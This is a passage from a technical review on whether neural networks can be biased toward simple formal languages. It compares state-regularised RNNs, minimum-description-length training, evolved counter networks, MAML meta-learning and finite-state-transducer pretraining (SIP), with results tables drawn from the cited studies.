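Wang and Niepert prove that as τ approaches 0, a network with no memory besides its hidden state becomes a deterministic finite automaton. In tests using GRUs with 100 units and 50 centres, they recovered the smallest correct automaton every time on Tomita grammars 1 to 4 and 7. The networks used only as many centres as the language required, although the loss didn't penalise using more. But Wang and Niepert tried centres only on grammars that an ordinary GRU had learned within an hour, which excluded grammars 5 and 6, so the results don't show that centres make difficult regular languages easier to learn.

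On non-regular languages, a GRU with 50 centres and a low temperature can distinguish at most 50 nesting depths. An LSTM can avoid this limit because the centres restrict only its hidden state, leaving the memory cell free to count. But its gates normally read the hidden state, which can no longer carry the count, so Wang and Niepert added peephole connections that let the gates read the cell directly.

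They trained these networks on about 22,000 strings of letters and brackets, with one kind of bracket nested up to five deep. Strings with depths of 6 to 10 helped decide when training stopped. The table shows the error rates on new strings:

| Test strings | LSTM | With centres | With centres and peepholes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, up to 200 symbols | 0.2% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Depth 10 to 20, up to 200 symbols | 34.1% | 31.3% | 0.3% |
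| Depth 20, up to 1,000 symbols | 54.3% | 54.0% | 2.0% |

Centres alone hardly helped with deep nesting and made shallow strings harder. With both centres and peepholes, the network mostly used two centres, for "accept" and "reject", and kept the nesting depth in its cell. But it needed plenty of data: with about 1,000 training strings, its error on the deepest test strings was 38.0%. Wang, Lawrence and Niepert (2022), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions*, likewise describe the method as making networks behave more like automata with external memory.

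The bracket experiment has no network with peepholes but no centres, so the improvement could come from the peepholes alone. A test on palindromes does include such a network. Adding centres to it lowered the error from 28.4% to 10.5% on strings of up to 100 symbols, and from 41.5% to 29.8% on strings of up to 500. Centres therefore helped even on a language that isn't regular, but the remaining errors are large, as one would expect from a network that has counters but no stack.

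## Does minimising description length find the right grammar?

Training for short description length has produced exact networks for several languages that need a counter, but not yet for one that needs a stack. The method looks for the network with the smallest value of

bits to write down the network + bits to encode the training data with its help

A symbol to which the network gives probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so the data bits are the usual training loss, summed over all the data. Minimising description length adds the network bits, which measure the length of the network's description, whatever the level of its language in the Chomsky hierarchy.

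### Turning a network into bits

In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) describe a network as a list of units. Each entry gives the unit's activation function, bias and outgoing connections. Each connection has a target, a weight and one bit that shows whether it acts within the current step or carries a value to the next one. A linear activation function takes no bits to encode, squaring takes 2, ReLU, sigmoid and rounding down take 4 each, and a step function takes 8.

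Weights are fractions. A whole number is encoded as a 1 for each of its binary digits, then a 0, then the digits themselves, so a decoder can find where the number ends. For example, 2 becomes 11010 and 5 becomes 1110101. With one more bit for the sign, the weight 2/5 takes 13 bits.

A small weight can have a long description. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, compare the weights 0.1 and 0.02234. Encoded as a fraction, the first is 1/10 and takes 13 bits, while the second is 1,117/50,000 and takes 57. L1 and L2 penalties (L2 adds up the squares of the weights) would be lower for the second because it is smaller.

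### How much extra network can a better fit justify?

Suppose that in strings from aⁿbⁿ, each a is followed by another a with probability 0.7 and by the first b with probability 0.3. Nothing else in the string is uncertain. Each choice between a and b takes 0.88 bits on average, and a string has 3.33 such choices on average, so the best possible code needs about 2.94 bits per string.

A network can go below this figure on its training data by fitting chance patterns in the sample. But a saving of 0.01 bits per string over 1,000 strings is only 10 bits. Encoding a weight of 1 takes 7 bits, before the connection's type and target are encoded, so the saving is hardly enough for one extra connection.

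The same calculation favours a rule without a length limit. If the longest training string has n = 22, a network that rules out larger n fits the data slightly better. But only about one string in 2,600 has n above 22, so the limit saves about 0.3 bits over 500 strings. A limit saved far more in the earlier example, where every n up to 100 was equally likely.

### Evolving networks that count

The number of bits needed to encode a network, like the number of non-zero weights, changes in jumps, so Lan and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead of gradient descent. They started with 125,000 networks without hidden units, divided into 250 groups. At each step, the algorithm picked two networks from a group at random and replaced the worse one with a mutated copy of the better one. A mutation could add or remove a unit or connection, alter a weight or change an activation function. The search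 ran for 25,000 generations.

For comparison, they trained Elman networks, GRUs and LSTMs in 84 configurations. The table shows test accuracy with the larger of two training sets, which had 400 pairs of numbers for binary addition and 500 strings for the other tasks:

| Task | Evolved network | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 100% | 99.8% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 100% | 99.8% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ | 99.9% | 99.8% |
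| aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ | 100% | 98.9% |
| Dyck-1 | 100% | 10.8% |
| Binary addition | 100% | 79.4% |

For the first four tasks, accuracy is the share of predictable symbols that the network predicts correctly. For Dyck-1, it is the share of steps at which the network gives every illegal symbol a probability below 0.5%. The 99.8% accuracy on aⁿbⁿ is no better than that of a network that never predicts the end of the string.

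The evolved networks are small enough to check by hand. The one for aⁿbⁿ has a single hidden unit, which adds 1 for each a and subtracts 1 for each b. Its three output units give scores. The network replaces negative scores with 0 and divides the rest by their sum to get probabilities:

| Last symbol read | Counter | Score for a | Score for b | Score for the end | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
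| k-th a | k | 7/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | a 70%, b 30% |
| k-th b, k below n | n − k | −2/3 | 1 | 0.0000003 | b |
| n-th b | 0 | −2/3 | 0 | 0.0000003 | End of string |

The end-of-string score is always tiny, but after the last b it is the only positive score, so the end of the string gets probability 1. These rows cover every n, so they prove that the network is correct at every length if its arithmetic is exact. Lan and colleagues give similar proofs for four other languages and for binary addition. The proof for Dyck-1 covers which symbols can come next but not their exact probabilities.

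In the addition task, the network reads two binary numbers in parallel, starting with the lowest digits, so it only has to remember whether to carry a 1, which a finite automaton can do. The same objective led to a finite-state solution for addition and a counter for aⁿbⁿ, though nobody specified which kind of machine to look for.

To separate the effect of the objective from that of the genetic algorithm, they repeated the search on aⁿbⁿ with other objectives:

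| Search minimises | Hidden units | Connections | Test loss (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data bits alone | 126 | 299 | Infinite |
| Data bits and an L1 penalty | 6 | 23 | 0.553 |
| Data bits and an L2 penalty | 6 | 33 | Infinite |
| Data bits and network bits | 1 | 7 | 0.258 |

The loss is infinite if a network gives probability 0 to a symbol that occurs. The best possible loss is 0.258. This comparison covers only one language, but it is the clearest evidence for minimising description length in these studies, because only the objective changed.

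In their 2023 benchmark, Lan and colleagues allowed only linear, ReLU and tanh units in the networks. From 100 training strings, the search found a network that was correct on aⁿbⁿ for every n up to 35,000, the largest value they tested. The search failed on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, for which the earlier search had found a successful network from 500 strings. They suspect that the search caused this failure, rather than the objective.

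### Why is a stack harder to find?

The 2021 search also failed on Dyck-2, despite 20,000 training strings, twice as many networks and extra types of unit. The researchers knew a solution existed because they had built one by hand. Their network stores the stack as a whole number in base 3, with the digit 1 for one kind of bracket and 2 for the other. To push a bracket, it multiplies the number by 3 and adds the bracket's digit. As with Siegelmann and Sontag's stack, the number format limits the depth, here to about 15 brackets in 32-bit floating point.

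Encoding the hand-built network and the data together took 147,804 bits, compared with 148,497 for the best evolved network. The correct network therefore scored better on the objective, but the search didn't find it. Lan and colleagues suggest that a stack may be useful only when it is complete, so small improvements don't lead to one.

### A perfect LSTM that the usual losses reject

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, argue that the loss itself keeps ordinary training from finding a perfect counter, even with a better search. They built an LSTM with three hidden units that gives the correct probabilities for aⁿbⁿ at every length. Weights of 127 keep its gates almost exactly open or closed.

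They also trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations. The one with the best validation loss had seen values of n up to 21. It was correct up to n = 72, but from n = 73 it predicted the end of the string one b too early. The researchers then varied the weights of the perfect network and of this trained one, and recorded the lowest loss they found near each:

| Objective | Near the perfect LSTM | Near the trained LSTM |
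|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| With an L1 penalty of strength 0.1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| With an L2 penalty of strength 0.1 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Prediction loss alone barely distinguishes the two. Another LSTM, trained without early stopping, had a slightly lower loss of 0.357 but was only about 65% accurate on strings with n up to 1,500.

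The weight penalties steer training away from the perfect LSTM because its weights are large. Reducing a weight from 127 to 20 lowers the penalty and barely affects the gates. Training can then keep shrinking the weights until the gates leak, because a small leak adds little to the loss on short training strings.

Description length was lowest at the perfect LSTM, but this is weak evidence that minimising it finds the right grammar. Lan and colleagues moved the weights in random directions, which turns whole numbers into long fractions, so a wrong network with short weights would probably look like a minimum too. The trained LSTM's longer description may also include digits that rounding could remove without changing its predictions. The researchers acknowledge that an imperfect network with a shorter description could exist.

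### Does the objective keep a correct network?

Abudy and colleagues tested this with a genetic search that included a perfect network from the start, so the test shows whether the search keeps a correct network under a given objective, not whether it can find one. They used six languages, including nested sums such as ((1+1)+1) and a toy version of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep".

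The table shows the percentage by which the final network exceeded the optimal number of bits on test strings. A result can be slightly below zero because the test set is finite.

| Language | Network bits, before and after | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 139, 139 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 241, 241 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Dyck-1 | 113, 113 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
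| Dyck-2 | 579, 327 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested sums | 967, 431 | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Toy English | 870, 414 | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

The network bits are from the search that minimised description length. On aⁿbⁿ, the search with an L1 penalty found a network that encoded the training data in 34 fewer bits than the perfect network but took 321 more bits to describe, so minimising description length would have ruled it out.

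On Dyck-2, Abudy and colleagues' method selected an approximation over a perfect solution, although they write that it does the opposite. The final network was 252 bits shorter than the perfect one and needed only about 9 more bits to encode the training data. The search had not failed, because the imperfect network had the shorter total description length.

More data should reverse this result. When the search could change only weights and biases, it shortened the perfect Dyck-2 network to 490 bits without changing its fit. If the error rate stayed the same, about 19 times as much training data would make that network the better choice. This is consistent with the 2021 study, in which the hand-built stack had the shorter total on 20,000 strings.

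The test also barely measures performance on very long strings, because it weights each string by its probability. A network that rejected every aⁿbⁿ with n above 40 would need only about 0.00002 more bits per string after the researchers' adjustment for zero probabilities. The proofs in the 2021 study are much better evidence of length generalisation.

With the architecture fixed, minimising description length still gave the best results on Dyck-2 and toy English. On aⁿbⁿ, all four objectives came within 0.2% of the optimum.

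Abudy and colleagues also took perfect networks for the three simplest languages and trained them further by gradient descent, so they could not use description length as the objective. The differences were mostly small. The largest was on Dyck-1, where the gap grew from 0.8% to 5.0% with an L1 penalty, 4.4% with L2 and 1.0% with no penalty. They tried only one penalty strength.

### Can gradient descent minimise description length?

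Searching without gradients takes a lot of computation. Abudy and colleagues ran each genetic search on 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, whereas their gradient descent experiments took less than an hour on a personal computer.

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, developed a version for transformers that changes gradually. Instead of an exact value, each weight has a probability distribution. A weight takes few bits if it can vary widely without harming the predictions, or if it lies close to a value that many weights share. They tested this objective on parity:

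| Starting weights | Objective | Network bits | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Prediction loss | Not measured | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2.8 million | 60.4% |
| Set by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% |

All three networks fitted the training data perfectly. The objective strongly favours the hand-set solution, but gradient descent from random weights did not get near it. In a smaller experiment, the shared distribution collapsed into a single cluster, whereas the hand-set solution had several narrow ones. Making the objective differentiable therefore did not solve the search problem.

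Another approach avoids encoding the weights. The learner trains on some of the examples, uses the resulting network to encode the next batch, adds that batch to its training data and repeats. The total number of bits used, minus the number the final network needs to encode the same data, measures how much the network had to learn. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that this measure correlated above 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance on two image collections. They used it to assess networks rather than to train them, and only for test images like those in training.

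*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) trains a network by gradient descent, extracts a discrete machine from it by a fixed rule, and checks whether the machine agrees exactly with the target algorithm. This check requires knowing the target, whereas minimising description length requires only examples.

### The shortest rule depends on the data and the code

Even a search that always finds the shortest description can return the wrong rule. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of learning 0ⁿ1ⁿ from all binary strings of up to four symbols. Only two of these strings, 01 and 0011, belong to the language, and listing them can take fewer bits than describing the general rule. As in Perfors and colleagues' comparison of English grammars, memorising scores best only when there is little data.

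The results above also depend on using a code that gives simple fractions short descriptions. If every weight took 32 bits instead, all LSTMs of the same size would have equally long descriptions. Minimising description length would then be the same as minimising the ordinary loss, which doesn't favour the perfect LSTM. Shaw and colleagues prove that suitable codes for transformers come within a fixed number of bits of the best possible code as the networks grow. As with the choice of programming language, that fixed number can still matter for simple languages.

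A code can also exclude shortcuts by restricting what a rule may read. Yang and colleagues trained two transformers to evaluate nested expressions step by step. One could read all its previous working, and the other could read only the part it was currently solving. Both were nearly perfect when the working was within the training lengths. When it was 1.5 to 2 times the training limit, the unrestricted transformer got 14.2% of answers right, and the restricted one got 99.6%. Both were trained in the ordinary way, so the experiment doesn't test description length directly. Yang and colleagues also prove that an unrestricted model can represent the restricted rule with only a modest increase in size, so the unrestricted transformer did not fail for lack of expressive power.

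## Does training on formal languages first instil the bias?

Training on formal languages first changes what a network learns afterwards, but there is little evidence that it creates a preference for languages low in the Chomsky hierarchy. Recurrent networks seem to acquire reusable mechanisms, such as counters. Transformers can acquire a bias towards small finite-state machines if this first stage includes a description of each machine. Unlike a penalty, training on formal languages first does not change the loss function for the main task, so any bias has to come from the network's starting weights.

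### Learning where to start

McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tried to give an LSTM the preferences of a Bayesian learner, which weighs fit against prior probability, as in the comparison of English grammars. They set the prior probabilities with a small notation for languages. For example,

concat(A, plus(C), or(F, B))

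describes the strings made of an A, then one or more C's, then an F or a B. Languages that take fewer operations to describe are more probable. One operation can repeat a whole string, as in ACCDACCD, which takes a language beyond the context-free level. The prior therefore favours short descriptions, whatever the language's place in the hierarchy.

To transfer this prior to the LSTM, they used model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which looks for starting weights from which a network learns new tasks quickly. Each episode has four steps:

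1. Sample a language from the prior, then sample training strings and test strings from the language.
2. Copy the network and train the copy on the training strings in the ordinary way.
3. Measure the copy's errors on the test strings.
4. Adjust the original network's weights so that a new copy would do better after the same training.

If θ stands for the starting weights and U(θ) for the weights after step 2, the method minimises

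average over languages of (test loss at U(θ))

After meta-training, McCoy and Griffiths trained the LSTM on each of 56 languages that meta-training had not included. They scored it by comparing its most probable strings with those of the language. To reach a given score, an ordinary LSTM needed about ten times as many examples as a Bayesian program by Yuan Yang and Steven Piantadosi. The meta-trained LSTM needed about the same number as the Bayesian program. It also learned each language in at most 2.5 minutes, while the Bayesian program took between one minute and seven days.

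### Does the starting point act as a prior?

Starting weights can affect which solution a model learns, however long it trains. Suppose a model has two weights and the training data determines only their sum, which should be 2. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount, so a model that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), while one that starts at (3, 1) ends at (2, 0). Both results fit the data perfectly, so further training changes neither. As *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, a MAML-trained network differs from an ordinary one only in its starting weights, so any new bias must be in those weights.

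*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on formal languages first does not give the network a Bayesian prior. A prior is part of what a Bayesian learner optimises, so it counters overfitting however long the learner runs. McCoy and Griffiths's LSTM minimises only the prediction loss, and on small training sets they stopped after 6 to 15 passes through the data. When Well and colleagues trained one of the published networks for 55 passes, it overfitted on all 56 languages. The overfitting was clearest where few test strings had occurred in training, and it appeared in both regular and context-sensitive languages.

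This shows that meta-training didn't reproduce a Bayesian learner, but it may still have changed the network's bias. The ordinary LSTMs in the original comparison followed the same short training procedure and needed far more examples than the meta-trained network.

Well and colleagues also object to the score, which considers only the 25 most frequent strings. They tested whether the network predicted the end of the string at the right point for each n up to 1,000:

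| Language | Training strings | Largest n in training | Score on frequent strings | Largest n with the right ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 10 | 4 | 0.68 | 51 |
| aⁿbⁿ | 1,000 | 16 | 1 | 38 |
| aⁿbⁿ | 100,000 | 37 | 1 | 45 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 10 | 8 | 0.83 | 21 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 1,000 | 20 | 1 | 38 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 100,000 | 30 | 1 | 82 |

They conclude that the network generalises poorly, since the Bayesian program found rules for both languages that hold for every n. In the first row, though, the network could still end a string correctly at n = 51 after training on ten strings with n no greater than 4. It probably had a rough counter before it saw any of those strings. Ten thousand times as much data did not make that counter more exact, which fits the earlier finding that prediction loss barely distinguishes an exact counter from one that drifts.

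### Counters instead of simplicity

Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, tested directly whether the simplicity of the sampled languages matters. They generated 5,000 formal languages with description lengths spread evenly from 0 to 100 bits, then meta-trained some LSTMs mostly on the simple languages and others mostly on the complex ones. Both groups learned new languages much better than ordinary LSTMs did, and there was no real difference between the two. If meta-training had instilled the prior from which the languages were sampled, the LSTMs trained mostly on complex languages should have done worse.

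They then meta-trained each LSTM on a single language, changing which symbols stood for which at every episode. In each episode, the copy trained on strings of length 1 to 10 and the test strings had lengths of 11 to 20. They used nine languages:

| Level | Languages |
|---|---|
| Regular | aⁿ; all strings over an alphabet; brackets that close at once, as in {}{}{} |
| Context-free | aⁿbⁿ; a string followed by its reverse; nested brackets |
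| Context-sensitive | aⁿbⁿcⁿ; a string followed by its copy; crossing brackets |

LSTMs meta-trained on one context-free or context-sensitive language did better on the other languages than LSTMs meta-trained on all 5,000. Those meta-trained on a regular language did not consistently do better than ordinary LSTMs. With ten training strings, LSTMs meta-trained on a context-free or context-sensitive language learned even regular languages better than those meta-trained on a regular language.

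Goodale and colleagues conclude that meta-training gives the network mechanisms, such as counters, that later training can reuse. As further support, they found that GRUs, which cannot count without limit, gained nothing from the same meta-training.

Their explanation fits the rough counter in the previous table, and the result is evidence against trying to steer a network towards simpler languages by training it only on regular ones. However, the three regular languages are about as simple as languages can be, and in each the last symbol alone determines what may come next. A regular language that requires memory of earlier symbols, such as parity, might have taught the LSTM something useful. The GRU result is also less decisive than it looks, because the meta-training strings were at most 20 symbols long and a large GRU could in theory count that far as a finite automaton. Goodale and colleagues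 did not check the hidden states for counters.

The comparison of simple and complex languages is also limited, because even the "complex" group was trained on grammars of at most 100 bits. That group may still have learned a bias towards short rules over lists of memorised strings.

### Simulating finite-state machines

Lindemann, Koller and Titov (2024) make the most direct attempt to instil a bias towards regular structure. In *SIP* ("simulation-induced prior"), they train a Transformer to simulate finite-state transducers, which are finite automata that also write output as they read.

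*Enhancing Structural Inductive Biases of Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Semantic Parsing and Beyond* (Lindemann, 2025) describes the procedure, which starts with ByT5, a Transformer with 300 million parameters already trained on text in many languages. In the first stage, the Transformer is given a string and a description of a random machine, with one vector for each transition, and is trained to produce the machine's output. The training set has 40,000 machines with up to four states and five strings for each machine. After 20 passes through this set, the Transformer gave exactly the right output for 98% of strings on new machines.

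In the second stage, nobody knows which machine fits the task, so Lindemann replaces the description with 50 trainable vectors and trains them, along with the rest of the network, on examples of the task. In effect, training searches for a description of a suitable machine, but the network isn't limited to what a finite-state machine can compute.

Two tests measure the bias. In the length test, the target machine visits each state at most three times on the training examples, but visits some state at least four times on the test examples. The other test uses combinations of transitions that are missing from the training data. For example, a machine might delete leading zeros from strings of 0s, 1s and 2s, so that 0012 becomes 12. The training data includes strings with leading zeros and strings that start with 2, but none in which leading zeros come just before a 2. The network is then tested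 on strings such as 0021, which should become 21.

A machine for the intended rule needs two states, "still deleting" and "copying". A machine that handles only the strings allowed in training needs a third, because it must remember whether it has deleted a zero to reject a following 2. The length test works the same way, since a machine that limits the number of visits needs extra states to count them. Both tests therefore favour a network that prefers the smaller of two finite-state machines, but they don't test whether it prefers a regular rule to a context-free one.

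Lindemann and colleagues report that SIP improved this kind of generalisation, even for machines more complex than those in the first stage. They also report that it helped the network learn from a few examples how to edit text or convert spelling into pronunciation. The network's hidden vectors came to follow the states of the machine, although nothing in training required this. The machine's description seems to matter, because a version trained on the same strings without it could make only one pass over them before further training began to harm performance on later tasks.

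### Bias towards local sound patterns

Elsner and Black (2025), in *Sub-regular inductive biases in a phonological transformer*, asked whether SIP can also instil preferences within the regular class. They compared ByT5 with three SIP versions of it, which had practised on different machines:

- any finite-state transducers with up to four states
- strictly local ones, whose output depends on two neighbouring input symbols
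- tier-based ones, which apply a local rule after ignoring all symbols outside a chosen set.

They then taught the four networks artificial rules that change *a* to *A* when an *e* comes earlier in the word. Depending on the rule, the *e* had to come directly before the *a*, exactly one or two symbols further back, or at any distance.

Among the first three rules, every network needed fewer examples the closer the *e* was, even ByT5 without SIP. The preference for local rules therefore mostly existed before SIP, which Elsner and Black say strengthened it only mildly. SIP made more difference to the rule that applies at any distance. The network pretrained on strictly local machines learned it slowly, while the tier-based network learned it faster than the rule with a gap of exactly two. Neither bias was absolute, since each network could learn rules outside the class it was pretrained on.

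On real languages, a closer match between the first stage and the task did not always help. The tier-based network had an early advantage on Finnish vowel harmony, as expected. But the strictly local network was the slowest of the four to learn the German rule that a final *d* is pronounced as *t*, even though that rule is local. On a Polish dataset with 40 training examples, all four networks failed, although a symbolic learner designed for local rules can learn the pattern.

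Two rules of the same class could also differ in difficulty. Changing a *d* after an *a* was easier for all the networks than changing a *d* before an *a*, although the strictly local and tier-based networks had trained equally on both directions. Elsner and Black suggest that the second rule is harder because a machine that reads from left to right has to hold back the *d* until it reads the next symbol.

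### From brackets to natural language

For natural language, regular structure has been the least useful kind. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023), in *Injecting structural hints*, trained Transformers the size of GPT-2 small on a billion symbols of one artificial language, then on Wikipedia text in English, Japanese or Basque. The order of the results was the same in all three languages, from best to worst:

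1. Crossing brackets, which are not context-free
2. Nested brackets, which are context-free
3. Random blocks of ten symbols, each repeated once, which are regular
4. Random symbols.

Replacing just 1% of the nested brackets with crossing ones also improved the results significantly.

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky conclude that structure beyond context-free gives the better bias. The ranking is clear, but the level of the hierarchy may not explain it. Crossing brackets need only counters, which take less memory than a stack. They may stand out for a Transformer because a bracket's partner can be almost anywhere, so the network has to learn to look back over many positions. The regular language was also extremely simple, so its low rank is weak evidence about regular languages in general.

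Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, propose that the formal language a network is trained on first should contain the kinds of dependency found in natural language, and that the network's architecture should be able to compute it. On this view, the best choice depends on the later task and the network, and being at the lowest level of the hierarchy does not in itself make a language a better choice.

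A variant of SIP supports the point that the benefit depends on the task. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (Lindemann, Koller and Titov, 2024) replaced the finite-state machines with operations on the syntax trees of English sentences. With 100 examples of turning active sentences into passive ones, the accuracy of T5, a Transformer, rose from 40.2% to 57.9%. Accuracy stayed at about 3.5% on a task that moves the emphasis to a verb, which depends less clearly on the practised operations.

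The gains for language modelling may not extend much beyond prediction. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) first trained small Transformers on artificial context-free grammars, piano music, protein sequences or cellular automata (rows of cells that change by a fixed local rule). They then continued with English, Dutch and Chinese text. With the best of these first stages, the models reached a given prediction loss using about 60% of the data otherwise needed, counting both stages. But none of the first stages reliably improved results on tests of grammar and reading.

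Two comparisons by Veitsman and colleagues suggest caution in interpreting these gains. Training first on random numbers also lowered the loss slightly, so part of the benefit may come from better-scaled starting weights rather than from structure in the data. English Wikipedia text also worked much better for the first stage than any of the artificial data.

The evidence from recurrent networks is similar. McCoy and Griffiths trained their meta-trained LSTM on 8.5 million words that parents had said to children. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words among which a model is choosing:

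| Hidden units | Share of the data | Ordinary LSTM | Meta-trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | All | 19.75 | 19.67 |
| 1,024 | Half | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| 64 | 1/32 | 57.4 | 51.2 |

The meta-trained LSTM was better at judging sentences with several phrases in a row, such as "the book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue". Excluding these sentences almost eliminated its advantage on one grammar test (73.3% against 73.2%). It was also more likely to predict that a sentence would repeat the one before. Both changes match operations in the notation for the prior, the first regular and the second beyond context-free. The transfer therefore depended on the operations used in meta-training rather than on a level of the Chomsky hierarchy.

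### Would the Transformer results hold for recurrent networks?

The studies of SIP, its extension to sound patterns and the work with brackets all used Transformers, and none tested a recurrent network. Their results can't be assumed to hold for recurrent networks, because the same first stage can affect the two architectures differently. McCoy and Griffiths, for example, found that their meta-training worked less well for Transformers than for LSTMs.

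SIP trains a Transformer to track a machine's state through a string. A recurrent network's update already suits this task, so a recurrent network might gain less from SIP. But training doesn't reliably lead recurrent networks to the two-state automaton for parity, so training them first on many small machines could still help them find such solutions. Testing SIP on an LSTM or a linear recurrent network would be feasible, and more relevant to the proposal to favour simple languages than any of the experiments above.

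The ranking of brackets is harder to predict. An LSTM has counters but no stack, so by Hu and colleagues' second condition, crossing brackets should suit it better than deeply nested ones. The ranking might then be the same as for Transformers, but for a different reason. A GRU has neither counters nor a stack, so even crossing brackets may be of little use to it.
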